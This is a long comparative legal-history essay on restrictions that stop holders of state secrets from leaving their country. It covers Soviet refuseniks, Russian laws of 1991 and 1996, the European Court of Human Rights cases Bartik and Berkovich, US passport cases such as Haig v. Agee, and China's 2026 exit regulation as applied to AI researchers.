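Soviet officials disagreed about whether the commission existed. *Izvestia* wrote in December 1987 that no one had the right to review a secrecy refusal, while the deputy head of the visa service confirmed that a commission reviewed them. Foreign Ministry officials later told Helsinki Watch that the commission met about once a month, followed secret instructions and had made several hundred favourable decisions. Helsinki Watch knew of no refusal that the commission had overturned. Both accounts of its record could be true, because applicants who received a visa after a refusal had no way of knowing who had reversed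 the decision.

Rudolf Kuznetsov, the head of the visa service, gave the official explanation for these reversals. (He was presumably the Colonel Kuznetsov who had called Inna Kitrosskaya a security risk because of her husband.) He told an interviewer that the earlier refusals had not been wrong, but that some of the restrictions behind them had since become outdated. He also said that the commission questioned the applicant's former ministry closely and ruled for the applicant if the ministry's answers were poor. If so, the procedure had changed, since in 1976 Ivanov had said that the enterprise decided. But Kuznetsov did not say which restrictions had lapsed, and the sudden expiry of so many in the same two years is hard to explain except by politics.

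The last cases took until 1991 to resolve. The mathematician Anatoly Genis had applied in 1977 and had been allowed only menial work since. Lev Milman, aged 78, had applied in 1987, eight years after he retired. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two ‘state-secret’ Refuseniks Get Permission to Leave USSR* (1991) reports that in January 1991 Yuri Reshetov of the Foreign Ministry told an American delegation that Genis would soon be able to go and that access to state secrets would no longer prevent Milman from leaving. Any secrets Milman had learned at work were more than eleven years old by then. About 200 refuseniks remained.

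### From the draft of 1989 to the law of 1991

In January 1989 a Foreign Ministry official told Helsinki Watch that a new law would probably limit refusals on secrecy grounds to five years. The government submitted its draft to the Supreme Soviet that November, days after the Berlin Wall opened. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Cracks in the ‘Iron Curtain’*, deputy foreign minister Anatoly Kovalev said the law would replace a "collection of secret instructions, regulations and decrees".

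Helsinki Watch obtained the draft and thought its articles on secrecy were the main improvement. Employers would have to tell people in writing, when they started work, study or military service, how long their access to secrets could keep them in the country. Officials would also have to put refusals in writing. But in "exceptional instances" a ministry could ask the citizenship commission to extend the five-year limit, and the draft set no maximum for the extension. It was also unclear whether the limit would help people already in secret work. Someone refused permission to emigrate could appeal to the same commission, but the draft did not mention the courts.

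Deputies expected to pass the bill within weeks, but it took them eighteen months. The government mainly feared that too many emigrants and migrant workers would leave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Emigration Law Passed by Soviets*. A government memo put the cost of open borders at 11.8 billion roubles, including extra aircraft and millions of passports. Some deputies warned that the loss of talent would ruin Soviet science. Leonid Sukhov, a taxi driver from Ukraine, objected that "the weak won't leave, only the strong will." Brezhnev's Politburo had discussed the same worry privately in 1973, and deputies could now cite it publicly as a reason to restrict emigration, without invoking secrecy.

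The bill failed twice in one week before it passed on 20 May 1991, by 320 votes to 37 with 32 abstentions. Citizens would no longer need an exit visa or an invitation, only a passport for foreign travel. Officials could refuse the passport on listed grounds, including knowledge of state secrets, which could normally block travel for up to five years. Under section 12, before giving an employee access to secrets, an employer had to explain the travel restrictions and sign a written contract that the employee entered into voluntarily. A refused applicant could appeal to a cabinet commission and then to a court.

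The sources disagree about whether five years was the maximum. Human Rights Watch's *Russian Residence and Travel Restrictions* (1992) treats it as the maximum. But the Los Angeles Times' *Relaxed Soviet Emigration Policy Proves Easier Said Than Done, Travelers Find* reported that Vika Shakhet, a Moscow campaigner, complained in the week the law passed that the term could be extended indefinitely. The secretary of the later appeal commission also spoke of an extension for secrets of "special importance", so one was probably possible.

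Another problem, Human Rights Watch pointed out, was that the five years would presumably begin only after a person resigned from a sensitive post. A physicist who wanted to spend two weeks in Italy would therefore have had to give up his career and wait until 1996.

Parliament had planned for the law to take effect in July 1992 but gave the government six more months to prepare. By January 1993 the Soviet Union had dissolved, and Russia put the Soviet law into force as its own.

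### The appeals commission

The new law made secrecy refusals more visible. Anyone could now apply for a passport without an invitation, so thousands of people who had never thought of emigrating applied and were refused because they knew state secrets. The campaigner Leonid Paperno, who estimated in 1995 that fewer than 300 people were barred from emigrating and up to 8,000 from travelling, thought the second figure might be too low because many people expected a refusal and did not apply.

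Applications went to the visa office, but the security service, successor to the KGB, investigated at the applicant's workplace and usually decided the outcome. From 1993 a refused applicant could appeal to an interdepartmental commission. The prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, appointed its eleven members that May from the presidential administration, the security service, the General Staff, the defence industry, the Foreign Ministry and other bodies. Altshuler, whose organisation worked with the commission, called it the only body in Russia that judged such cases impartially. He also had no doubt that the government had created it to calm Western critics. On a visit to the United States in 1994, Chernomyrdin discussed the commission's work and assured Charles Vanik, by then out of Congress, that obstacles to emigration had come down and the Jackson–Vanik sanctions could be lifted.

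By October 1995 the commission had heard about 450 appeals and decided nearly 90 per cent of them for the applicant. The appeals came from only about 6 per cent of Paperno's 8,000. The Christian Science Monitor found that the commission rarely challenged the first five years and mostly overruled the security service's attempts to add more time, so the success rate is weak evidence of how people who had recently left secret work fared.

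Dmitri Kinkulhin, a radio engineer who wanted to visit his brother in Jerusalem, was one of the successful applicants. He had written programs for a company that built the Soviet satellite navigation system, and officials had refused him a passport even though the Russian and American governments were already discussing how to combine their systems. He learned of the commission from a sympathetic clerk at the passport office. The commission's secretary, Henry Lapin, recalled another applicant whose job had been to stamp "secret" on foreign journals that anyone could by then buy in a shop.

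### The Russian laws of 1993 and 1996

Russia passed its own law on state secrets in July 1993. Section 21 makes access to secrets conditional on consent to certain restrictions. Those listed in Section 24 include limits on foreign travel for the period set in the employment contract. Under this law, people were supposed to know the restrictions when they took the job, whereas in the Soviet system they signed a pledge of secrecy and the state decided afterwards what else it entailed.

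The dispute over the law on leaving the country lasted longer. The State Duma, the lower house, passed the bill in December 1995, and the upper house rejected it twelve days later. A conciliation committee then worked on it for six months. Altshuler, who helped draft the bill, writes that the security service and the military tried to remove every mention of the appeals commission and to weaken the role of personal contracts. At the last meeting, in July 1996, Paperno argued against four lobbyists from the security service. The lobbyists lost on both points but won an extension of the five-year limit.

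The law that the Russian Federation (1996) adopted that summer deals with cleared people in five articles, given here as they stood in 2004:

- Article 15 lets the state restrict someone who has had access to top-secret or especially important information and has signed a contract accepting the restriction. It can last at most five years from the day he last saw such information. If the information is still sensitive, a commission on the protection of state secrets can extend the term, up to ten years in all.
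- Article 16 entitles him to a written notice with the reason, the length of the restriction, and the name and address of the organisation responsible for it.
- Article 17 allows an appeal to the interdepartmental commission, which must answer within three months, and then to a court.
- Article 18 sends his passport to the office that issued it, for safe keeping until the restriction ends.
- Article 19 requires servicemen to get their commanding officer's permission to go abroad.

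Article 15 does not cover the lowest grade of secrecy, plain "secret". At the Vilnius institute for radio-measurement devices, a similar rule would have exempted everyone with form 3 clearance, who made up more than 70 per cent of the staff with KGB-approved clearance. The article's five-year limit runs from a person's last actual contact with secret material, so on paper someone who held a clearance but never used it should be free to leave.

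The Moscow engineer of the 1970s, who had a form 2 clearance, would have gained most from article 16 of the 1996 law. He did not know which of his former employers had objected to his leaving, or how long the restriction would last. Under the 1996 law he would have been told the end date and the address of the organization that had objected, and he could have appealed in court.

The table compares the four texts.

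| | Decree of 1986 | Draft of 1989 | Law of 1991 | Law of 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest secrecy refusal | No limit | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years from last access |
| Extension | Not needed | Yes, no maximum | Apparently yes | Up to 10 years in all |
| Appeal | None | Citizenship commission | Cabinet commission, then court | Interdepartmental commission, then court |

### Arkady Bartik

Arkady Bartik's case shows how these rules applied to a cleared specialist. From 1977 he worked at Raduga, a state design bureau for rockets near Moscow. In 1989 he signed an undertaking that mentioned a ban on foreign travel "except as permitted by relevant laws", and in 1994 he signed a milder one without a travel clause. He resigned on 20 August 1996, the day after the new law replaced the Soviet one. Early the next year his father fell ill in Germany, and Bartik applied for a passport to visit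 him.

The passport office's one-sentence refusal cited a recommendation from Raduga and barred him until 2001. In February 1998 the appeals commission unanimously upheld the ban without giving reasons.

Bartik went to the Moscow City Court, which did examine the secrets. It found that he had used two workbooks containing extracts from top-secret documents. Officials had asked other design bureaus in writing whether some of the information was still sensitive, but nobody had replied. The court relied instead on Raduga's deputy director for security, who testified that the bureau's own documents were still top secret. In September 1999 it ruled the restriction lawful. The ban ended on 14 August 2001, and Bartik got his passport ten weeks later and moved to the United States.

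The process was much better than anything OVIR had offered, because Bartik knew who had objected and when he would be free to travel, and a judge heard a witness. But the witness worked for the employer that had recommended the ban. The 1996 law's requirement for new contracts with cleared staff, which Altshuler's group had fought for, did not help him either. Raduga had not signed one with Bartik, so the Russian government relied on the 1989 undertaking instead.

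In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the first time on a travel ban imposed solely because someone knew state secrets. It found that Russia had violated Bartik's right to leave the country. In this and later cases, the court reasoned that a person can pass on a secret in many ways without going abroad or even meeting anyone. Sakharov had shown this in 1975 when he carried his typescripts into the Norwegian embassy. A foreign service can question someone at length more easily abroad than by post. That is a fair argument for watching a rocket designer, but it does not show that every holder of top-secret papers must stay in the country for five years.

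Russia had promised to end the practice when it applied to join the Council of Europe, the organisation behind the Strasbourg court. In January 1996 the Council's assembly recorded that Russia intended to stop restricting the travel of people who knew state secrets "with immediate effect", apart from restrictions generally accepted in other member states. The founding members had never restricted such people's private trips. Seven months later Russia wrote the five-year limit into law. By the end of 2005 it was the only member state that still stopped people who knew state secrets from taking private trips abroad.

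### Ten more cases

The European Court of Human Rights returned to the question in *Berkovich and Others v. Russia* (2018), which combined the complaints of ten men. Nine had served in the army or the security service. The tenth, Gennadiy Berkovich, had worked since 1973 at an institute that designed air defence weapons.

Berkovich's employer had sent him on six trips to France, China and Greece. The last was in 2004, the same year he last saw confidential material. When he left the institute that September, it kept his passport, and the authorities barred him from private travel until February 2009. The Moscow City Court saw no contradiction between the work trips and the ban, saying that the institute had needed him on those trips and could not have sent anyone who knew less. Another applicant, an officer of the General Staff, was barred from holidays abroad until 2014 but could travel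 at any time on missions for the Defence Ministry.

Officials may supervise a business trip more closely than a holiday, but someone who wanted to sell an air defence design could still have done it in Athens in 2004. The rule seems to address the risk that a person will act without his employer's permission, which also worried the Soviet travel commissions.

Igor Boldyrev, an army officer, visited his elderly parents in Estonia more than ten times while serving. After he retired, the authorities barred him from travelling abroad until 2012. A court held that his parents' poor health had "no legal significance". His mother died in November 2009, and he could not get a passport to attend her funeral.

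By then people could no longer turn to the commission, which had held no hearings since June 2004 and which the government disbanded in March 2005. Russian courts did set some limits on travel restrictions. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down an army instruction that made civilian staff ask permission for private trips, because only a federal law could impose such a rule. In June 2012 the Constitutional Court held that past access to secrets was not enough to justify a ban. Officials also had to consider what the person knew, how sensitive it still was, and why he wanted to travel.

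This is close to what the refuseniks had asked for in 1987, but it seems to have had little effect. Four of the ten men lost in the lower courts after the ruling. One was an investigator in Krasnodar, barred because he had read a top-secret file about a theft of property. People who won in Russian courts had no reason to go to Strasbourg, so we can't tell from the ten cases how often those courts applied the ruling properly.

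The ten men's cases are better evidence of what the five-year limit achieved. Each man was given a date when his ban would end, and no ban ran much beyond five years after he had left his job. Meiman, by contrast, waited 33 years after his last secret work. Berkovich received a passport about five weeks after his term expired. None of the ten had his term extended towards ten years. Anyone given such an extension would have had good reason to complain, so extensions may be rare.

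But the maximum became the usual term. In all four cases where the judgments show when the person last had access, including Bartik's, the authorities imposed the full five years. A fixed limit saved officials from deciding whether a particular secret was out of date, and they could apply it to a rocket design and a theft file alike. The limit did not help people still in secret work, who have to resign before the five years begin.

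It also did not protect cleared people from the consequences of having relatives abroad. Under one applicant's contract with the security service, he would lose his access, and so his job, if a family member even began applying to live abroad. According to The Moscow Times' *Russians With Relatives Living Abroad Could Lose Access to State Secrets* (2015), the Constitutional Court in January 2015 upheld the withdrawal of clearance from an officer whose son was studying overseas, reasoning that access to secrets is a privilege. The Soviet government had introduced a similar rule in 1987.

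### Russia since the Strasbourg rulings

The Strasbourg judges left it to the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers to work out what Russia had to change. Russia had responded to the earlier judgments by sending copies to courts and ministries. In 2019 its Justice Ministry claimed to have solved the problem, since people could appeal to the Foreign Ministry and often won. Meduza's *Russia says it's fulfilling its obligations as a member of the Council* (2019) found that this was untrue and that such appeals had become rarer than ever. New complaints were still arriving. A former security officer applied to the Strasbourg court over the same kind of ban in October 2019, and the European Court of Human Rights' *Baranov v. Russia* (2020) treats the case as a follow-up to Berkovich's.

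The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, and the European Convention on Human Rights stopped binding it that September. A Russian barred from travel since then cannot complain to the European Court of Human Rights, although the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights still applies to Russia.

Passport controls have tightened since the invasion of Ukraine. The 1996 law already required people barred from leaving the country to hand over their passports for safekeeping, and since December 2023 a government decree has given them, including those with access to state secrets, five days to do so. Press reports in 2023 also described security officers collecting the passports of senior officials and managers of state companies, out of concern about leaks and defections. The five-year limit does not help these people while they keep their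 posts, because the term starts only when their access to secrets ends.

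## What the United States restricts when a secret-holder leaves

The papers for the refuseniks' Moscow symposium included a memorandum on American travel restrictions. According to the archive record of Blishchenko and colleagues, Jonathan Cohen of American University's law school wrote it in July 1987 to answer a question from Donna Arzt, a law professor who campaigned for Soviet Jews.

A Soviet official who wanted to argue that both sides did the same thing had some evidence. In the 1950s the State Department kept scientists at home by withholding their passports, and in 1981 the Supreme Court let the government cancel the passport of a former CIA officer.

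### Linus Pauling's passport

In January 1952 Linus Pauling, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, applied for a passport to attend a Royal Society meeting in London on 1 May. The meeting was about the structure of proteins, and was partly meant to settle an argument over his alpha helix, a coiled arrangement of atoms. In February Ruth Shipley of the State Department's passport division refused him because the trip "would not be in the best interests of the United States". Oregon State University's chronology *Proteins, Passports, and the Prize (1950-1954)* records that Albert Einstein and Senator Wayne Morse both protested. After the meeting was over, Pauling's fourth attempt got him a passport valid only for England and France, until 1 October.

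The reasons Pauling reported were unrelated to secrets. He had spoken against building the hydrogen bomb and objected to loyalty oaths. He told the Academy of Achievement in an interview that officials had complained his anti-Communist statements were not strong enough. Chemists at the Soviet Academy of Sciences had meanwhile attacked his theory of chemical bonds as "pseudoscientific" and hostile to Marxism.

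His next refusal, over a trip to India, took nearly four months. Pauling described it in a letter to the Secretary of State that corrected the department's own version (Pauling, 1954). He applied on 11 September 1953, offered three times to supply more information, and got no reply. On 15 December, the day before he was due to sail, a woman telephoned to say there would be no decision in time, and he cancelled his lectures in Athens. A week later an official in New York told him, "I have been ordered to tell you that your passport has been refused", and he cancelled his lectures in Jerusalem too. His lawyer then learned that the refusal was only tentative, which meant Pauling could not appeal.

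At an informal conference on 29 December, an official ran briefly through a large number of items in Pauling's record. These were the first allegations he had heard, thirteen days after he should have left. He answered them in an affidavit the next day. The department then said it would do nothing before 4 January, two days after the Indian Science Congress opened, and he withdrew the application. Shipley later wrote that the department had been unable to act because he had come to Washington without his records. (Oregon State University's chronology has him visiting Israel and India that season, but his letter, written within six months, is better evidence.)

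Pauling's treatment was similar to Zhores Medvedev's in most respects. It differed mainly because Pauling had a lawyer, a senator and newspapers on his side and could name the official responsible. Unlike Medvedev, he did not lose his job or spend time in a mental hospital. The State Department refused him a passport again in July 1954 and on 1 October. Later that month he won the Nobel Prize in chemistry, and the department gave him a passport to go to Stockholm. When Sakharov won his Nobel Prize in 1975, the Politburo forbade him to travel to collect it.

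### The Court limits the power

For most of American history, citizens could leave the country without a passport. Congress required one in wartime, and a 1952 law extended the requirement to any national emergency the president proclaimed. Because the president had proclaimed such an emergency, the passport now worked much like a Soviet exit visa, and officials could stop a citizen from leaving by withholding it.

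In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the State Department's refusal of passports to two alleged Communists, the painter Rockwell Kent and the psychiatrist Walter Briehl. Both had declined to swear whether they had ever belonged to the party. The Court held that the right to travel is part of the "liberty" that the Fifth Amendment protects, and that Congress had never authorised the Secretary of State to refuse passports over beliefs or associations. It found that past secretaries had refused passports mostly to people who owed the country no allegiance or were breaking the law. It did not decide how far Congress could restrict travel.

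On the same day, in *Dayton v. Dulles*, the Court decided the case of the physicist Dayton, who wanted to do experimental research in India. This is the closest American parallel to the refusal of a Soviet scientist, because the allegations involved espionage. The Secretary said that Dayton had associated with suspected members of the Rosenberg spy ring and had allegedly been in a New York apartment used to microfilm material for a foreign government. The justices saw associations but no act in the written findings, and ruled that the reasons were as impermissible as in Kent's case. They left open whether undisclosed grounds might have been enough. OVIR never had to produce written findings, so nobody could examine its reasons in this way.

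Congress had passed a law against Communists' travel, but it took effect only in October 1961. The law made it a crime for a member of a registered Communist organisation to apply for or use a passport. Elizabeth Gurley Flynn, the party's chairman, and Herbert Aptheker, who edited its theoretical journal, lost their passports in January 1962 and sued. In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964) the U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down. The justices objected that it presumed every member would endanger the country abroad and gave no member a chance to show otherwise. It applied regardless of what the member knew about the organisation, how active he was, and why and where he was travelling. It would punish a member for using a passport to read manuscripts in Oxford but not for going to Canada to plot against the United States. The justices also said Congress had "less drastic" ways to protect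 security.

A law that kept every cleared engineer at home, regardless of what he knew or where he was going, would have the same faults and would probably be struck down for the same reasons, though the Supreme Court has never considered one. Russia's Constitutional Court took a similar position in 2012, when it told officials to consider what a person knew and why he wanted to travel.

### Philip Agee

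The government regained part of this power in a case that did involve secrets. Philip Agee worked for the CIA from 1957 to 1968, much of that time under cover abroad. In 1974 he announced a campaign in London "to expose CIA officers and agents" and drive them out of the countries where they worked. He and his collaborators identified hundreds of people. Britain, France and the Netherlands deported him.

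In December 1979 the Secretary of State revoked Agee's passport under a 1966 regulation, which covered anyone whose activities abroad were causing or likely to cause "serious damage" to national security or foreign policy. An American consul delivered the decision to him in West Germany, with the reasons and an offer of a hearing there on five days' notice. Agee sued instead, conceding the government's factual allegations for the purposes of the suit. Two lower courts ruled for him, finding that Congress had not clearly authorised the regulation.

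In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, by seven votes to two, the State Department's policy of revoking passports on national security grounds. The majority held that Congress had approved the policy by leaving it alone for years while legislating on passports. They also relied on the wartime travel law of 1918, whose main purpose was to stop "renegade Americans" from taking military information abroad. Soviet officials gave the same reason for refusing exit visas.

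Agee argued that a court order to obey his secrecy agreement would have been enough. The majority answered that nobody could enforce such an order outside the United States. That is also the best argument for the Soviet exit restrictions, because a secrecy pledge is much harder to enforce once the person who signed it has left the country.

William Brennan and Thurgood Marshall dissented. Brennan wrote that *Kent* required proof that secretaries had actually refused or revoked passports on such grounds, not merely claimed the power to do so. The majority had found only three such occasions in 33 years. He was also alarmed that the government's lawyer, answering a justice's question at the hearing, said the Secretary could refuse a passport to someone who wanted to go to El Salvador to denounce American policy there. Harry Blackmun, who voted with the majority, admitted that the Court was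 quietly cutting back its earlier rulings.

Agee's position was almost the reverse of a refusenik's. The government gave him papers that were good only for returning to the United States, so he could not lawfully use an American passport to go anywhere else. Had he gone home, however, he would have been unable to leave lawfully, as the refuseniks were, because since 1978 it has been illegal for an American to leave without a valid passport, even in peacetime, unless the president grants an exception.

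The regulation targeted what Agee was doing abroad. The Secretary had no grounds to act against a retired colleague who knew the same names but kept quiet. Under their rule, Soviet authorities would have refused both of them permission to leave.

### Travel and disclosure

Americans who hold a clearance need permission for private trips abroad, and the requirement ends when the clearance does. A directive from the Director of National Intelligence, which took effect in June 2017, requires them to submit an itinerary and get approval before they travel. Their agency can refuse if it thinks the risk is too great. Those who go anyway can lose their clearance, and probably their job, but the directive does not prevent them from leaving the country.

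The duty to keep secrets continues indefinitely after the job ends. Agee had signed a contract promising not to publish anything about the CIA or intelligence work, "either during or after the term of my employment", without the agency's prior approval. This covered harmless material as well as classified information, because the agency had to read the text to tell which it was. Other cleared people sign a standard nondisclosure agreement, which also has no fixed end date but does not require them to submit everything they write.

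These rules would have restricted Sakharov's memoirs more than his trip to Oslo. An American bomb designer who sent a similar manuscript abroad without clearing it could expect prosecution, but one who had left secret work seven years earlier would not have needed his old employer's permission to go and collect a prize.

### Working for a foreign government

Since 2022 the United States has also restricted whom some former intelligence staff may work for. The original law, passed in December 2014, only required them to report jobs with foreign governments for up to two years, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Intelligence Employees Must Report Foreign Jobs* explains. Congress rewrote the law in March 2022 and again that December. The current terms are in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*.

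The head of each intelligence agency decides which posts the law covers, based on how much access they give to sensitive sources, methods or other exceptionally sensitive matters. Contractors and attached military personnel count as employees. For 30 months after leaving such a post, a person may not work for a foreign government, or for a company mainly controlled or financed by one, if the work concerns national security, intelligence, the military or internal security. For China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria, the ban is permanent. The restrictions cover unpaid advice as well as employment.

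An agency head can waive either ban for up to five years at a time. Time under a waiver does not count toward the 30 months. Former staff must also report any such job when they accept it and at least once a year afterwards, with no end date. Deliberately breaking the ban or failing to report carries up to five years in prison.

Congress requires agencies to tell employees about the restrictions when they take up a covered post. The permanent ban applies only to people who held such a post after the agencies had issued new regulations, which had to explain how staff could opt out of covered posts. Since 2024 an agency has also been able to give a written opinion on whether a particular job would break the law. The scientists who met in Brussels in 1987 had asked Moscow to give people the same kind of notice before they began secret work.

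The law applies based on a person's post, regardless of how sensitive their field is. The Department of Energy's *Reporting Requirements for Former DOE-IN Employees* applies it to the department's intelligence office. A weapons designer in the same department is not covered unless he also holds a covered intelligence post. Separately, the U.S. Code's *Prohibition on Former Members of the Armed Forces Accepting Post-service Employment* bars former service members from security work for certain foreign governments, again with waivers of up to five years.

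The Office of the Director of National Intelligence acknowledged in *Issuance of Intelligence Community Directive 712* (2023) that some of these jobs may serve American interests.

### Barring disclosure and barring departure

The table compares the rules for someone who has worked with top-secret papers.

| What the person wants to do | Soviet Union, 1970s | United States now |
|---|---|---|
| Take a private trip while still in the job | Needs an exit visa, after a KGB check | Needs the agency's approval |
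| Emigrate five years after leaving the job | Needs an exit visa, which officials can refuse without a time limit | Needs only an ordinary passport |
| Publish a memoir of the work | Must keep the pledge of secrecy and pass the censor | Must keep classified material out; former CIA staff need approval first |
| Do security work for a foreign government | Can seldom get abroad to do it | Former staff in covered intelligence posts must wait 30 months, or for ever with six countries |

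American law mostly forbids particular acts, such as disclosing a secret or taking a certain job, and punishes people after they commit them. These prohibitions apply both at home and abroad. The Soviet rule stopped people from leaving because of what they might do abroad. It kept Meiman in Moscow, but he still talked to foreign reporters there.

The American approach is sometimes stricter. A former officer in a covered post can never advise the Russian army without a waiver, whereas the Russian law of 1996 limits travel bans to ten years. But the former officer can visit Moscow, marry and settle there. Irina Brailovsky's plan to move to Israel and do computer science would have broken none of these American rules.

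Passport revocation fits the contrast less well, since it restricts movement to prevent future harm. The Secretary of State decides what counts as "serious damage", and the passport holder gets a hearing only after the revocation. Even so, the government applied a published standard to Agee and gave him written reasons, and three levels of court heard his case, whereas most refuseniks were told the decision orally.

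A Soviet official could still object that generosity was easy for the United States. Very few Americans with secrets wanted to move to the Soviet Union, so the U.S. government never had to decide whether to let a few hundred missile engineers go there at once. The 1966 regulation was broad enough to use against some of them, and a Secretary might have tried.

The two governments can be compared by how often they used their power. The appeals court in Agee's case found six passport refusals or revocations, going back before 1926, that even arguably concerned one person's threat to security or foreign policy. That count must have left out most of the refusals to suspected Communists, and the State Department could not produce full statistics because it filed its records by name. Russia alone was still preventing thousands of people from leaving on secrecy grounds more than two years after the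 Soviet Union dissolved.

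## Exit controls on AI researchers in China and proposals elsewhere

China also stops specialists from leaving, and since 2025 it has been extending its controls to people who develop artificial intelligence. Some of these controls are set out in a public regulation on leaving and entering the country, which came into force on 15 September 2026. But most of the information about AI staff comes from press reports that quote unnamed people and describe approvals the regulation does not mention.

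### From advice to exit bans

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI founders and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. This was not a ban, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a May 2026 Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. The Journal said officials worried that travellers might reveal confidential information, and that the United States might detain one of them as a bargaining chip. Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the telecoms company Huawei, at American request in 2018. Fear that a foreign government would detain the traveller was not one of the usual Soviet motives.

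That March The Information, a technology news site, reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely because the company's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding their passports. DeepSeek had become famous in January for a cheap model that rivalled American ones. Chinese state enterprises commonly hold their senior executives' passports. It is unclear from the report whether High-Flyer adopted the practice by choice or on official instructions.

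The authorities went further with Manus, an AI firm that started in China and moved to Singapore before Meta bought it for US$2 billion. The Financial Times reported that they had barred two co-founders from leaving China while they investigated the sale. CISTEC (2026), a Japanese body that advises exporters on trade controls, dates the press reports to March 2026 and mentions only the chief executive. The government eventually ordered Meta to unwind the purchase.

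### Approval for staff of private firms

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that people doing advanced AI work at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval before going abroad. Officials had told some startup founders, researchers and executives that the rule applied to them. Previously, some private-sector engineers only had to report their travel plans. Beijing had for years restricted travel by prominent university researchers, nuclear scientists and executives of state firms, and the new rule extended such restrictions to private companies.

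According to Bloomberg's sources, the authorities choose people more for their importance to the country than for their rank or employer. If that is right, the list resembles Kapitsa's detention in 1934 more than a Soviet secrecy refusal, since an engineer could be on it without ever having held a clearance.

The report is unconfirmed, but it is plausible because it describes an extension of an existing practice. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous and did not know how many people the approvals would cover. The industry ministry did not answer Bloomberg's request for comment, and nobody has published the list or the criteria. China's state secrets law already requires people in classified posts to get approval for foreign travel. It could provide a legal basis if the government has classified some of the firms' work, but Bloomberg does not say that it has.

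### What the regulation allows

The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the regulation on 29 June 2026. Premier Li Qiang signed it on 22 July and the government published it on 31 July, according to The Star's *China to tighten entry and exit controls from Sept 15* (2026). The official English summary, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), mentions safety warnings for tourists and "restrictive measures" but not technology.

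The Chinese text, *国务院关于出境入境管理的规定* (2026), has 19 articles. Article 4 lets officials bar a Chinese citizen from leaving in three situations:

- The police have detained him for getting travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally. The ban lasts six months to three years from the end of the punishment.
- He has broken the law abroad and endangered national security and interests. The ban lasts six months to three years from his return.
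- He has broken rules such as those on export control or technology trade, in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The article sets no length for this ban.

The technology ground matters most to an AI researcher, and it is the only one of the three without a time limit. The drafters set limits for the other two in the same article, so they evidently could have set one here.

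In published answers to reporters about the regulation (2026), officials from the Justice Ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and the immigration administration said some people had left the country in breach of the rules and then illegally transferred technology abroad. They gave no examples or numbers.

Lawyers disagree about how broad the technology ground is. CISTEC reads article 4 as clearly allowing a ban on anyone who may threaten national security, even if that person has broken no specific rule on exports. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, say there must be a violation, and that officials may not stop people merely because of their occupation or employer. The text supports Song and Guan because it requires both a breach and a possible danger. But the breach can be of "export control, technology import-export administration, or other regulations",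 according to Sinocism's English translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), which leaves open what else might count.

The difference may not matter much in practice. The exit and entry law, in force since 2013, already lets State Council departments bar people from leaving if they think those people may endanger national security and interests, even if they have broken no rule. The authorities did not need the regulation to bar the Manus founders, which they did six months before it took effect.

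Under the new rules, only a department of the State Council, such as the Commerce Ministry, can restrict departures on technology grounds. County-level offices can restrict them in cases of document fraud or illegal border crossing. Some critics have overstated the change. *中19條出入境新規9月上路* ("19 new exit and entry rules take effect in September"), in the Chinese-language American newspaper World Journal, reports alarm that county-level offices can now restrict departures.

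Article 3 may affect more researchers than article 4. A traveller's stated reason for leaving must be true and lawful, and officials can ask for documents and electronic data to check it. If he has made a false statement, they can refuse him travel papers or stop him at the border. An engineer who says he is going on holiday but has a job interview in his calendar could be prevented from leaving, even if nobody showed that he had endangered any technology. Article 3 sets no time limit either.

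### The export list

Because the technology ground depends on a breach of other rules, it widens whenever they do. On 16 October 2026 the Commerce Ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that 23 of them are AI technologies, including large language models, agents, chip designs and computing clusters. The limits for models, such as 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) or a place in the world's top ten, apply to exports of technology and do not determine who may travel.

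The list was still a draft, open for comments for a month. But ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found that companies had to register exports of the 40 technologies immediately, including exports they had begun but not finished. Companies must also register a change of control to a foreign owner, so the rule would apply to a sale like that of Manus.

Export rules also restrict travel when the traveler knows the controlled technology or carries it on a laptop. Song and Guan advise companies to consider whether oral communication, remote access or a portable device could amount to a transfer abroad. They recommend written records before staff travel and an advance review when someone plans to join a foreign competitor. Cautious companies will probably refuse permission more often than the law requires, as Soviet institute directors did out of similar caution.

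### Notice and appeal

Under article 6, the department that imposes a ban must inform the person in writing of the facts, reasons, legal basis and available remedies. It may withhold this information if disclosing it could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "other such circumstances". Border officers may tell the person only what the department has passed on.

Feng Zhenghu, a Shanghai activist, published the most careful criticism of this article. In 2009 he lived in Tokyo's Narita airport for about three months because China would not let him back in. Cowhig (2026) translates his essay in *Those Words "May Refrain from Informing"*. Feng accepts that article 6 creates no new power to ban anyone, and that a person can still challenge an unlawful ban through administrative reconsideration or in court. He objects that officials can leave a mistake uncorrected for longer if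 the victim does not know about it. He also thinks "may affect" is too low a threshold, and that "other such circumstances" could be read to include officials' convenience or disputes over speech.

A person might therefore not learn of a ban until they reach the airport. Song and Guan write that notice comes before the restriction, but the article does not specify when the person must receive it. National security is also the most likely reason to withhold notice in a technology case, so the exception could cover many of the people restricted on the technology ground.

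Another weakness of reconsideration is that a request to review a State Council department's decision goes to that same department. The applicant may go straight to court instead. Bartik could at least take his case to a Russian commission drawn from several bodies before he went to court.

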